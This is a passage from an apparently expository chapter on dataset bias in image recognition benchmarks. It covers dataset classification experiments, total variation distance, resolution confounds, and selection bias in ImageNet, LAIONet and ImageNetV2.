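| Average | 2.251 | 1.912 | 1.977 | 2.050 | 2.022 | 2.032 | 1.871 |

The native model has the lowest loss in every row, by a margin that depends on how similar the datasets' origins are. LAION and DataComp come from the same archive and went through similar filters, and they are nearly interchangeable. On DataComp's images, the LAION model's loss is 1.787 and the native model's is 1.772. A model trained on YFCC's Flickr photographs does poorly on both. The task uses no labels, so label bias cannot explain these differences, which must come from the images. Loss does not translate simply into accuracy, however, and the table does not show how many cars or people a model would miss.

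Liu and He also trained a model on a mixture with one sixth of its images from each dataset, keeping the total number the same. It had the best average, 1.871, but was not the best on any single dataset. When the training task was instead to fill in hidden parts of an image, the differences were much smaller. The mixture again had the best average, and on DataComp it tied with the models trained on DataComp and LAION. Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce bias. But the mixture contained images from all six test datasets, so unlike the models in Khosla's tests, the model trained on it was not tested on an unfamiliar dataset. Its average therefore does not show how well it would do on a seventh.

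## Whether a model can tell which dataset an image came from

A cross-dataset test needs two datasets with a common task, which web-scale collections rarely have. Torralba and Efros's 2011 paper also contains a test whose only labels are the names of the datasets the images came from. A model trains on images from several datasets, then predicts which of them each unseen image came from. They called this test "Name That Dataset", and later researchers call it *dataset classification*.

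If the datasets were all fair samples of one visual world, no model could identify an image's source more often than by guessing. A model that does better must be using something that occurs more often in one dataset than in another. Statisticians use the same procedure to check whether two samples come from one distribution. As *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes it, a researcher labels the items of one sample 0 and those of the other 1, shuffles them together, trains a classifier on part of the mixture, measures its accuracy on the rest, and calculates how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high. The classifier must be tested on held-out items because a large network can memorise the source of every training image.

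### What the accuracy measures

For two datasets of equal size, the accuracy of the best possible classifier has an exact meaning:

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

TV is the *total variation distance* between the datasets. It is half the sum, over all possible images, of the absolute difference between an image's frequency in one dataset and its frequency in the other. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no image could occur in both. It equals the share of one dataset that would have to be replaced to match the other's distribution.

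Suppose that images come in only three kinds, and that nothing else distinguishes dataset A from dataset B.

| Kind of image | Share of A | Share of B | Difference | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scene | 50% | 20% | 30 points | A |
| Person indoors | 40% | 40% | 0 points | either |
| Product on a white background | 10% | 40% | 30 points | B |

The differences add up to 60 points, so TV is 0.30. The best classifier labels every street scene as A and every product as B, and guesses at random on images of people. It correctly labels 70% of A's images (50% plus half of 40%) and 60% of B's (40% plus half of 40%), for an average of 65%, which equals (1 + 0.30) / 2.

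A trained classifier may miss differences that a better one would find, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on total variation distance (TV), which is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, where they use the identity to check how closely artificial data resembles real data. A classifier that does no better than guessing therefore doesn't show that two datasets match. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and trained networks to tell its images from those in the old test set, using 1,600 images from each. The best network reached 53.1% on 800 other images, too close to 50% to rule out luck, although models' accuracy at the ten classes had fallen on the new set.

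Liu and He also trained a classifier to tell images in the ImageNet validation set from those in Recht and colleagues' new version of it. The two sets look very similar, but with 8,000 training images from each, the classifier reached 81.8% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.64.

With three or more datasets, the classifier's accuracy no longer converts into a single distance between datasets. Random guessing is right 1/N of the time for N datasets, and a higher accuracy shows only that at least two of them differ.

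### The game in 2011

Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets and trained a linear SVM to identify which dataset an image came from. They tried four simple descriptions of an image: a greyscale thumbnail, a colour thumbnail, a summary of the scene's overall layout, and counts of typical edge patterns. On 300 new images from each dataset, the best of the four was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

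The classifier mostly confused collections of whole scenes with other scene collections and collections of single objects with other object collections, especially Caltech-101 with Caltech-256. Torralba and Efros accept that much of what distinguishes the datasets comes from their different goals, as some contained city streets and others countryside, and some contained professional photographs and others snapshots. Datasets with different goals can be easy to tell apart even if each represents its own subject well.

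"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) also tested a classifier on a single kind of object, using cars cropped from five datasets with bounding boxes. The classifier identified the correct dataset for 61% of the cars, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and PASCAL showed cars from unusual angles. LabelMe's cars resembled SUN09's, except that small objects often stood in front of them. These differences are more worrying for a benchmark than differences in scenery, such as town or country, because all five sets of images were meant to show the same kind of object.

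### The game with web-scale datasets

Liu and He expected modern collections to be harder to tell apart, since their builders had aimed for variety and filtered less by hand. They took a million training images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp and trained ConvNeXt, a modern image-recognition network, to name the source of a single image. It was right on 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible combinations of three datasets from their six. The lowest accuracy, 62.8%, came from a combination that included the closely related DataComp and LAION. With all six datasets at once, the network reached 69.2%, compared with 17% for guessing.

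Identifying which dataset an image came from does not require a powerful network. Even AlexNet reached 77.8% accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp. A ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters, compared with 27 million in the standard version, reached 72.4%.

People found this task much harder than models did. Twenty machine-learning researchers each classified 100 images. They had no time limit and could browse the labelled training images. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. The fourteen with computer-vision experience did no better than the rest. Some of the clues they reported were sound, such as white backgrounds in DataComp, but others, such as the presence of people, apply to all three datasets. In 2011, most people in Torralba and Efros's labs had scored over 75%, but their task was far easier because they were matching each dataset to its three most recognisable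 images.

Liu and He checked whether the network had memorised its training images by drawing three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC alone. With up to 1,000 images in each, the network learned the training labels perfectly but scored about 33% on new images. With 100,000, it could not learn even the training labels. On the real datasets, by contrast, more training images raised accuracy on new ones. The network had therefore learned patterns that differ between the three real datasets.

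These regularities might be trivial, such as the compression settings of one website. Liu and He tested this by damaging both the training and the test images in ways that should remove such traces:

| Damage to the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong random noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

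Liu and He concluded that a network trained to tell three image datasets apart used more than low-level traces. They also tested whether this training had taught the network anything about what images show. They froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it computes from images. This procedure, called a *linear probe*, shows what information the embeddings hold. The probe reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 68.0% for one trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Learning to name the three datasets had evidently taught the network something about objects, though not very much.

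### Which information gives a dataset away

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the regularities that let a classifier tell datasets apart. They converted the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp into forms that keep one kind of information and discard most of the rest, then trained a new classifier on each form. Their training runs were shorter than Liu and He's, so accuracy on the original images was lower, at 82.0%.

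| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Images squeezed into a compact code and rebuilt | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Broad shapes and shading only | 70.4% |
| Map of which kind of object each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
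| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| List of the objects present | about 52% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

A classifier can tell which dataset an image came from far more accurately than guessing, even after almost any of the alterations tested. Shuffling 16 × 16 pixel squares within each image hardly lowered accuracy, so the classifier does not need the overall layout. Even the average colour helps, because YFCC's photographs are darker than those in the other datasets.

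The rows cannot be added up, because the same fact can be captured by more than one of them. For example, the caption, outline and average colour of a shoe on a white background can each help identify its dataset. Each row shows how well a classifier can do using only one kind of information, not how much the classifier in the top row relies on it.

The caption rows are the most informative about whether the datasets differ in subject matter. Zeng and colleagues used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to write the captions and trained a text classifier only on them. The classifier's accuracy of 64% to 66% therefore mostly reflects what the images show. Some visual quirks could still affect the captions, since a captioning model may describe a blurred picture in vaguer words, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they used for conversion have biases of their own.

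Several methods of summarising the captions gave similar descriptions. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people. DataComp has many products, logos and graphics on plain backgrounds, and the fewest different objects per image. CC falls in between. Zeng and colleagues suspect that DataComp's filters caused some of these differences, because the filters favoured images that resemble ImageNet's, which tend to show a single object.

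### The resolution objection

Liu and He tried to prevent the network from using image size as a clue. At test time they resized each image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then cut a 224 × 224 square from the middle, so all inputs had the same dimensions. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the original size remains detectable afterwards. Enlarging a 100-pixel image fills in most of the new pixels by averaging their neighbours, which makes it blurry, while a large photograph stays sharp when shrunk. If datasets contain different mixtures of sizes, a network can use this difference in sharpness to tell them apart.

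The datasets differ in their mixtures of image sizes. DataComp images are the most common at around 100 pixels (the average of height and width), and CC images at around 640 pixels. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, the errors were concentrated at sizes where the datasets overlap. DataComp and LAION, which have similar mixtures of sizes, were hard to separate, but their contents are probably similar too because they have a common origin.

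To separate size from content, they generated textures that depict nothing and gave them to the trained networks. Each network classified between 746 and 831 of the 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels as DataComp, and between 493 and 571 of the 1,000 made at 640 × 640 as CC. This shows that the networks respond to resolution when an image depicts nothing, but not how much resolution affects their classification of photographs.

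Saleknia and Sabokrou ran two further experiments on real images. In the first, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, to blur the differences that ordinary resizing leaves. In the second, they resized each image to 224 × 224 and back to its original dimensions, then subtracted one version from the other. The network had to name the dataset from this *residual image*, which contains only what resizing had changed.

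| Network | Ordinary images | Two-step resizing | Residual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2% | 70.9% | 88.5% |
| MViTv2 | 86.5% | 68.4% | 89.4% |
| EfficientViT | 85.0% | 71.6% | 88.9% |

Two-step resizing lowered the networks' accuracy by 13 to 18 points, which is strong evidence that traces of resolution contribute to the usual result. But the networks were still about twice as accurate as guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou say that the extra step weakens the traces without removing them, so some of the remaining accuracy may also come from resolution. However, a 112 × 112 image has only a quarter as many pixels as a 224 × 224 one, so some of the drop may come from lost detail about the subject. Liu and He's network still reached 78.4% on images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, though it had a hundred times as many training images.

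The residual images gave higher accuracy than the originals, but they still contain some content. Resizing a large photograph changes its fine detail, such as the edges of leaves and lettering, which depends on what the photograph shows. Its residual therefore reveals something of its subject as well as its size. An image smaller than 224 pixels should lose almost nothing when enlarged and shrunk back, so its residual should be nearly blank, which reveals its size. The accuracy on residuals therefore reflects both image size and subject.

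### Measuring content by clustering

Saleknia and Sabokrou think that no amount of cleaning will make dataset classification a measure of content, because a classifier trained to find differences will use whatever superficial ones remain. They propose leaving the dataset names out of training. They turn each image into an embedding with DINOv2, a network trained to give similar embeddings to different crops and recoloured versions of the same picture. They reduce each embedding to 20 numbers and group the images into three clusters by similarity with a standard algorithm. Then they match clusters to datasets in the way that puts the most images in the right one, and count those images.

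When trained without dataset names, the method correctly identifies whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp 47% of the time, against 33% for guessing. It works where clear classes exist, since it recovered 82% of CIFAR-10's labels and 84% of the labels in a set of cat and dog breeds. Larger versions of DINOv2 did much better on CIFAR-10 but no better on the three web datasets. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the separability of the web datasets "largely vanishes" once training no longer uses the dataset names.

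There are two reasons to doubt this reading. A linear probe on the same DINOv2 embeddings correctly identified the source of 67% of the images, so the embeddings hold much more information about the datasets than the clusters show. Clustering also sorts images by whatever varies most, which may not be what distinguishes the datasets. Suppose two datasets are each half dogs and half cars, but one was photographed entirely indoors and the other entirely outdoors. An algorithm asked for two clusters would probably separate dogs from cars, and so match only 50% of the images to the right dataset, the same as guessing.

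Saleknia and Sabokrou answer each point. They tried between two and ten clusters, and the clusters matched the datasets only weakly each time, though four would be enough to reveal the difference in the example. But ten is still very few for images of everything on the web. To test the probe, they used an AI upscaler to make sharper copies of DataComp's images, changing the resolution but keeping the content. Clustering scored 50% at telling the copies from the originals, the same as guessing, while a linear probe on DINOv2 embeddings scored 77%. Embeddings that are supposedly unaffected by such things still carry traces of resolution, as well as of the camera and file compression, so some of the probe's 67% on the web datasets is suspect too.

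The clustering figure is therefore probably too low as a measure of differences in content, and the probe's figure may be too high. The text classifier's 64% to 66% accuracy on captions is better evidence than either, because the classifier can detect softness or crispness only through the captioning model's choice of words. This result suggests that content alone separates the three datasets fairly well, and that resolution accounts for a good deal of the rest of the 84.7% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou also found differences in content among the images their method clustered correctly, with people, interiors and clothing in CC, products in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC. Zeng and colleagues found largely the same differences.

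In medical images, models may identify the source dataset mostly from low-level features. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy at identifying which of four public datasets a chest X-ray came from, compared with 25% for guessing, and suggests scanner hardware, image processing and text markers as possible causes. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that models could identify the source of a chest X-ray from brightness and texture, and that the shape of the anatomy mattered little.

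### From telling datasets apart to wrong scores

Dataset classification can prove that two datasets are not both fair samples of the same visual world. The total variation distance between the old and new ImageNet test sets, for example, is at least 0.64. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them must therefore be at least 0.32 away from any world that both are supposed to represent. The test cannot show which one. It also cannot detect a bias that both datasets share, and it misses label bias because the classifier never sees the datasets' labels.

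The effect on a score depends on the model. In the example with three kinds of image, a model that recognised everything in the street scenes and nothing in the product pictures would score 30 points higher on dataset A than on dataset B, while a model that did equally well on all three kinds would score the same on both. If annotators label both datasets by the same rules, the gap in a model's accuracy can be anything from zero to TV, here 0.30 or 30 points.

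A model's score can fall between two datasets that are hard to tell apart. A fall of 10 points requires a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.10 between them, at which the best possible classifier would be right 55% of the time. Recht and colleagues' classifier scored 53.1% on CIFAR-10, which is hard to distinguish from 55% with their 800 test images, so its failure to separate the old and new sets is compatible with a sizeable drop. A classifier easily separated the old and new ImageNet sets, but models lost only 11 to 14 points. TV is an upper limit on the fall in score, but a trained classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit on TV, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the fall.

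Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested both whether a classifier could tell datasets apart and how the performance of a tumour-detection model changed between them. Their reference set was microscope images from three hospitals that used the same scanner, which they compared with images from two other hospitals that had different scanners. A simple classifier could readily tell either new hospital's images from the reference. They scored the tumour model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random healthy one. AUC fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital, a severe loss on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. At the other it rose by 0.03 to 0.05, although by one of their measures of distance that hospital's images were about twice as far from the reference.

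*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, also reports cases where the data shifted harmlessly. It calls total variation an unsigned measure because total variation shows that the data changed but not whether the change helps or hurts.

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tried to predict how much accuracy a model would lose on a new dataset from that dataset's distance from ImageNet. They measured some of these distances by training a classifier to tell the datasets apart. They fitted a formula relating distance to lost accuracy on artificially distorted images, then tested it on collections that differed naturally, such as the new ImageNet test set and a set of sketches. None of the common distances gave reliable predictions. The change in a model's average confidence in its own answers worked much better,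 cutting the prediction error by 46%. Unlike some distances between datasets, confidence depends on the model as well as the images.

A dataset classifier can help correct a score if it shows where two datasets differ. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, compare road tests of self-driving cars, in which one software version may score better because it met easier traffic. They train a classifier to tell two sets of recorded driving scenes apart. If it does not reliably beat guessing, they leave the scores alone. If it beats guessing by a small margin, they find the types of scene that are over- or under-represented and reweight them, much as weighting by 1/s corrects for selection. If the margin is large, they stop, because knowing where the differences are then adds little. In their test on artificial data, 53% accuracy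 counted as a small margin and 65% as a large one.

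## Selection bias: which images get into a benchmark

*Selection bias* arises when an image's chance of getting into a dataset depends on the image's properties. ImageNet's builders kept only about one in ten of the images they downloaded. Rejecting that many does not by itself cause bias, because a random tenth would represent the whole collection well.

In the filter equation from the opening section, s(x,y) is the probability that image x with label y gets into the dataset. For a single class y, the equation becomes

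p_D(x|y) = p_W(x|y) · s(x,y) / Z_y

where Z_y is the average of s over all the world's images of that class. If s has the same value for every image of a dog, it cancels out, and the dataset's dogs are a fair sample of the world's dogs. Dogs may still be too common or too rare as a class, like the sheep in VOC, but anyone who knows the true frequencies can correct for that by reweighting the class scores. If s varies from one dog picture to the next, the dataset misrepresents what dogs look like in pictures, and hardly any benchmark records the values of s that a correction would need.

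### Search and human filtering

An image had to pass two stages to get into ImageNet, so its chance of inclusion is a product:

s(x,y) = P(a search for y returns x) · P(people accept x as y, once a search has returned it)

To collect candidate images, ImageNet's builders sent the synonyms that WordNet lists for each class to several image search engines. Where these returned too few images, they added a word from the parent class or translated the query into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. A keyword search finds only published pictures that the engine connects with the word. A wedding photograph with a dog asleep in the corner is very unlikely to appear in a search for "dog".

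The search engine's ranking also affects which images get into a benchmark. Flickr can sort its results by "relevance" or "interestingness", but Recht and colleagues sorted by upload date when they collected new images for ImageNet's classes. They avoided the other two settings because Flickr's ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet, and would then favour photographs that those models already recognise.

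In the filtering stage, workers on Mechanical Turk saw 48 images at a time with a definition of the class, and ticked those that contained the object. They were told to select images regardless of clutter, other objects or partial occlusion, but to leave out drawings and paintings. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who accept it as showing its proposed class. The threshold for keeping an image differed by class, and the builders' publications do not give the values.

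Suppose the rule was seven votes out of ten. An image's chance of getting in then depends steeply on how readily people recognise the object:

| Share of all workers who would accept the image | Chance of at least 7 votes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98.7% |
| 70% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 17.2% |
| 30% | 1.1% |

A photo in which nine in ten people would recognise a dog is nearly six times as likely to enter the benchmark as one in which half would, although the label would be correct for both. Models also do worse on images whose subject fewer people recognise (those with low selection frequency), so this filtering raises their scores.

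Low agreement among workers can come from a vague class name rather than a difficult picture. Recht and colleagues found that images of African elephants had selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0, while workers often took the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, to mean fingernails. A vague class name can therefore affect which images get into a benchmark as well as their labels.

### Selecting by caption or by sight

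Keyword search uses mostly the words around an image, while the workers look at the image itself. Shirali and Hardt (2024) argue in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that this difference explains much of ImageNet's character. They describe it with two causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows point from each cause to its effect.

In both graphs, a class Y gives rise to an image X and an accompanying text T. In one graph, someone selects images by text alone, so only T has an arrow into the selection S. In the other, which represents ImageNet, people see the image before deciding, so X also has an arrow into S.

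When selection uses only the text, S tells us nothing about the image beyond what the text already does:

p(x | t, S=1) = p(x | t)

The images of a class in the finished dataset are then a mixture over captions:

p(x | y, S=1) = Σ_t p(x | t, y) · p(t | y, S=1)

Selection can change how common each caption is, but not the range of images that go with a given caption.

Suppose half of the world's dog photographs are captioned "our dog" and the other half "our dog at the beach". Close-ups make up 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, so they make up half of all dog photographs. Choosing by caption alone can give a set with anywhere from 40% close-ups, if every photograph has the beach caption, to 60%, if none does. Someone who sees the pictures can choose only close-ups.

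Shirali and Hardt call captions an *information bottleneck* because a short caption carries much less information than a picture. Selecting images by caption protects less against selection bias when captions describe appearance. A search for "close-up of a dog" would return close-ups without anyone looking at an image. Shirali and Hardt therefore matched captions only to a class's name and definition.

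### LAIONet, an ImageNet chosen by caption

Shirali and Hardt built a version of ImageNet from LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from web pages, to see what ImageNet might have looked like if people had not selected its images by looking at them.

1. They kept a pair if its text contained one of the WordNet synonyms for an ImageNet class. This left 21 million pairs.
2. They compared each text with the name and definition of the class, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They kept pairs whose two texts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) This removed texts that used the word in another sense, such as "puma" for the sports brand instead of the cat.
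3. They dropped pairs that matched more than one class, images that LAION marks as unsafe, and images in which the name of the class appeared as written text.

*LAIONet* has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its threshold is 0.82 because a higher one would have lost many more classes.

Shirali and Hardt then tested four families of models trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet's validation set, and most of the best models lost at least 10 points. These scores weight every class equally, as ImageNet does with its 50 validation images per class. When Shirali and Hardt weighted each class by how often it occurs in LAIONet, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points, partly because the models did worse on more common classes. Giving a rare dog breed the same weight as an everyday object is also a selection decision, and here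 it raised the models' scores.

Two other versions of LAIONet gave similar results. One used MPNet, a text-only model, instead of CLIP to match captions. The other kept only the 50 best-matched captions in each class, to make it more like ImageNet's validation set.

| Version of LAIONet | Images | Classes | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions matched by CLIP | 822,000 | 915 | 5 to 12 points |
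| Captions matched by MPNet | 831,000 | 938 | 10 to 15 points |
| 50 best-matched captions per class | about 40,000 | 915 or 938 | 7 to 10 points |

Shirali and Hardt attribute the fall in accuracy to LAIONet's greater variety. They used CLIP embeddings to measure how similar the images in each class were to one another. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. The models did worst in the classes where this difference was largest. A model trained mostly on typical examples of an object would do worse on a wider range of them.

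### Did seeing the images make the difference?

LAIONet and ImageNet differ in many ways besides how their images were selected, so a difference in variety alone does not show that the workers caused it. Shirali and Hardt offer three further tests of whether they did.

In one test, they varied how strictly people had filtered the images. They used the three versions of ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set from Recht and colleagues, which have average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Images within a class were more alike in the stricter versions. The 0.73 version was about as varied as LAIONet, and the 0.93 version was closest to ImageNet. This is the best of the three tests because the versions came from the same pool of Flickr images and differ only in how Recht and colleagues used the workers' votes.

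Another test used ImageNet-Captions, a project that recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's images. If text alone had decided which images got in, each image's text should match its class. Most did, but a substantial minority matched poorly, and for those, on average, at least 5% of the other classes matched better than the correct one. Something other than the English text must have led to their selection, but not necessarily how the image looked. ImageNet's builders also searched in other languages, and a Dutch caption would probably match an English definition poorly even if the search had found the image by that caption.

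For the remaining test, Shirali and Hardt took each recovered ImageNet caption and found the LAION image with the most similar caption. If selection had ignored the images, pictures with nearly the same caption should be equally varied in both collections. In almost 70% of classes, the LAION images were significantly more varied. This test assumes that people on Flickr and people on the rest of the web attach similar pictures to similar words. A shop's product photograph and a holiday snapshot could both have the caption "leather handbag", and a difference between the two sources would look just like an effect of the workers' selection. They acknowledge that the recovered texts may be incomplete, and that many ImageNet captions had no close match in LAION.

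### CLIP's part in the comparison

A more basic difficulty is that LAIONet's images were not selected purely by text. LAION's builders had already discarded every image-text pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. CLIP computes that similarity partly from the image, so the image itself affected selection in LAIONet as well. Shirali and Hardt then selected mostly by caption, though they also used software to read any writing in the images and removed 1.1% of them on that basis.

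The CLIP filter probably makes LAIONet differ less from ImageNet than an unfiltered sample of the web would. CLIP gives an image a low score when it fails to recognize what the caption describes, so removing low-scoring images should leave more typical examples of each class. Even so, ImageNet is less varied than LAIONet. But the filter weakens the claim that LAIONet's images approximate the true range of each class, p(x|y).

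Using CLIP to filter LAIONet also weakens one of Shirali and Hardt's supporting arguments. To show that LAIONet's images are no harder than ImageNet's, they had CLIP classify both sets by choosing the class whose name and definition best fitted each image. Its accuracy on the two sets differed by only 2%. But CLIP had already helped to remove the images it could not match to their captions, so it was bound to do fairly well on the rest. Shirali and Hardt concede that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet, but they attribute this to its training on images and texts together. A caption can also name something the picture does not show, and nobody checked how many of LAIONet's labels are wrong in this way. Such errors would lower every model's accuracy.

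CLIP also measured the similarity of images within a class. Saleknia and Sabokrou's work on web datasets suggests that embeddings record more than an image's subject, including traces of its resolution. Nearly all of ImageNet's validation images come from Flickr, whereas LAION's come from all over the web, so some of LAIONet's extra variety may be in file size and picture style rather than in the objects. ImageNet's workers were also told to leave out drawings and paintings, which no step in building LAIONet removes. Leaving them out is a bias if the benchmark is meant to represent all images on the web, but not if it is meant to represent photographs.

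The version built with MPNet removes only part of the reliance on CLIP. It shows that the fall in accuracy does not depend on how CLIP interprets captions, but CLIP still filtered the underlying collection and measured the similarity of the images. Measuring the fall in accuracy did not require CLIP, and the fall was large in every version. Together with the comparison of the three ImageNetV2 versions, this is good evidence that choosing images by looking at them narrowed the range of images in ImageNet. It remains unclear how much of the fall of 5 to 12 points comes from that filtering.

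### Repeating ImageNet's recipe

If filtering has such an effect, models should score differently on two benchmarks built by the same recipe but with slightly different strictness. ImageNetV2 is the best-known case. Recht and colleagues gathered 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, using images from the year after the 2012 ImageNet release, or from the two years after it for classes that needed more. At least ten workers judged each candidate in grids that also contained some of ImageNet's original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for the old and new images with the same workers.

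They then matched the two sets class by class. They sorted each class's original images into five bins by selection frequency, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones. Finally, they reviewed the images themselves and replaced wrong ones and near-duplicates, repeating this 33 times until the set stopped changing. That review raised model accuracy by about four points, so it cannot explain why accuracy was lower on the new set.

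The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the old ones, which looked like a close match. Accuracy nevertheless fell by 11 to 14 points. Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions from the same candidates:

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
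| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | Images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions come from Flickr, and Recht and colleagues checked the labels in each by eye. Changing only the strictness of the selection moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the weakest and the best neural networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and similar small networks.

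### Why the fall does not look like overfitting

On the matched version, a simple line describes how each model's accuracy changed:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 60% on the old images scores about 46.4% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% scores about 68.6%. Each 20-point gain on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of about 22.2 points on the new one, a slope of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19). The models rank in nearly the same order on both tests.

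Overfitting would have pushed the slope below 1, as the opening section explained. Recht and colleagues also made five substitute validation sets of 50,000 images each from ImageNet's training images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, five times, each time replacing one substitute set in the training data with the official validation set. Its top-5 accuracy on the held-out substitutes was between 92.55% and 92.62%, compared with 92.5% on the official validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If ResNet-50's design had particularly suited the official validation images, the network should have done worse on the substitutes. Recht and colleagues caution that researchers also tune their models on the training images, so the substitutes are not completely untouched.

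A slope above 1 may seem to show that newer models cope better with new images. Recht and colleagues describe a simple mathematical model in which it needs no such explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill k, and it gets an image right with probability Φ(k − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Averaging over all the images gives

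accuracy = Φ( (k − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracy leaves the fraction in brackets. If a new test set has harder images on average but the same spread of difficulty, every classifier's fraction falls by the same amount.

The two models from the opening section illustrate this. The best one scored 82.9% on the old images and AlexNet scored 56.5%, which correspond to 0.95 and 0.16 on the inverse scale. Subtracting a third from each and converting back gives 73.1% and 43.3%. The actual scores on ImageNetV2 were 72.2% and 44.0%. A single shift in difficulty reproduces both drops to within one percentage point, and the weaker model loses more because its accuracy is on a steeper part of the curve. Recht and colleagues stress that this illustrates how such a line could arise and is not an established explanation.

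It is less clear why the new images should be harder. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues had found a similar result in a small test with CIFAR-10, in which nine graduate students labelled the images that models most often got wrong. On average, the students did 0.8 percentage points better on the new images than on the old ones.

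### Matching on noisy votes

Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in the workers' votes kept the two sets from matching. When two images from different sources each get seven votes out of ten, the share of all workers who would accept each one is likely to differ.

Selection bias has been compared to sorting coins. Pile A contains trick coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the trick coins but are still fair, and only new flips would reveal the difference.

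Flickr searches return both good and bad matches for a label, while ImageNet's images have already been filtered to remove bad matches. If a Flickr image and an ImageNet image receive the same number of annotator votes, the Flickr image is therefore more likely to have received that many by chance.

A simple mathematical model shows how large the effect can be. Let s now stand for an image's true selection frequency. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution in ImageNet. Beta distributions are a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and the mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α+β). The density of Beta(α+1, β) is that of Beta(α, β) multiplied by s and rescaled, so ImageNet contains proportionally more of the images that people readily accept:

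p_ImageNet(s) = ((α+β)/α) · s · p_Flickr(s)

Each image receives n votes, and v of them are in favour. To match the two sets, the builders accept a Flickr image with a probability proportional to the ratio of how often v votes occur in ImageNet to how often they occur among the Flickr candidates. For these distributions, the ratio works out as

P_ImageNet(v) / P_Flickr(v) = ((α+β)/α) · (v+α)/(n+α+β)

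An image with true frequency s gets n·s votes on average. The new set therefore contains images of frequency s in the proportion

p_new(s) = p_Flickr(s) · ((α+β)/α) · (n·s+α)/(n+α+β)

Splitting n·s + α into its two terms, and using the first equation to replace s · p_Flickr(s), gives

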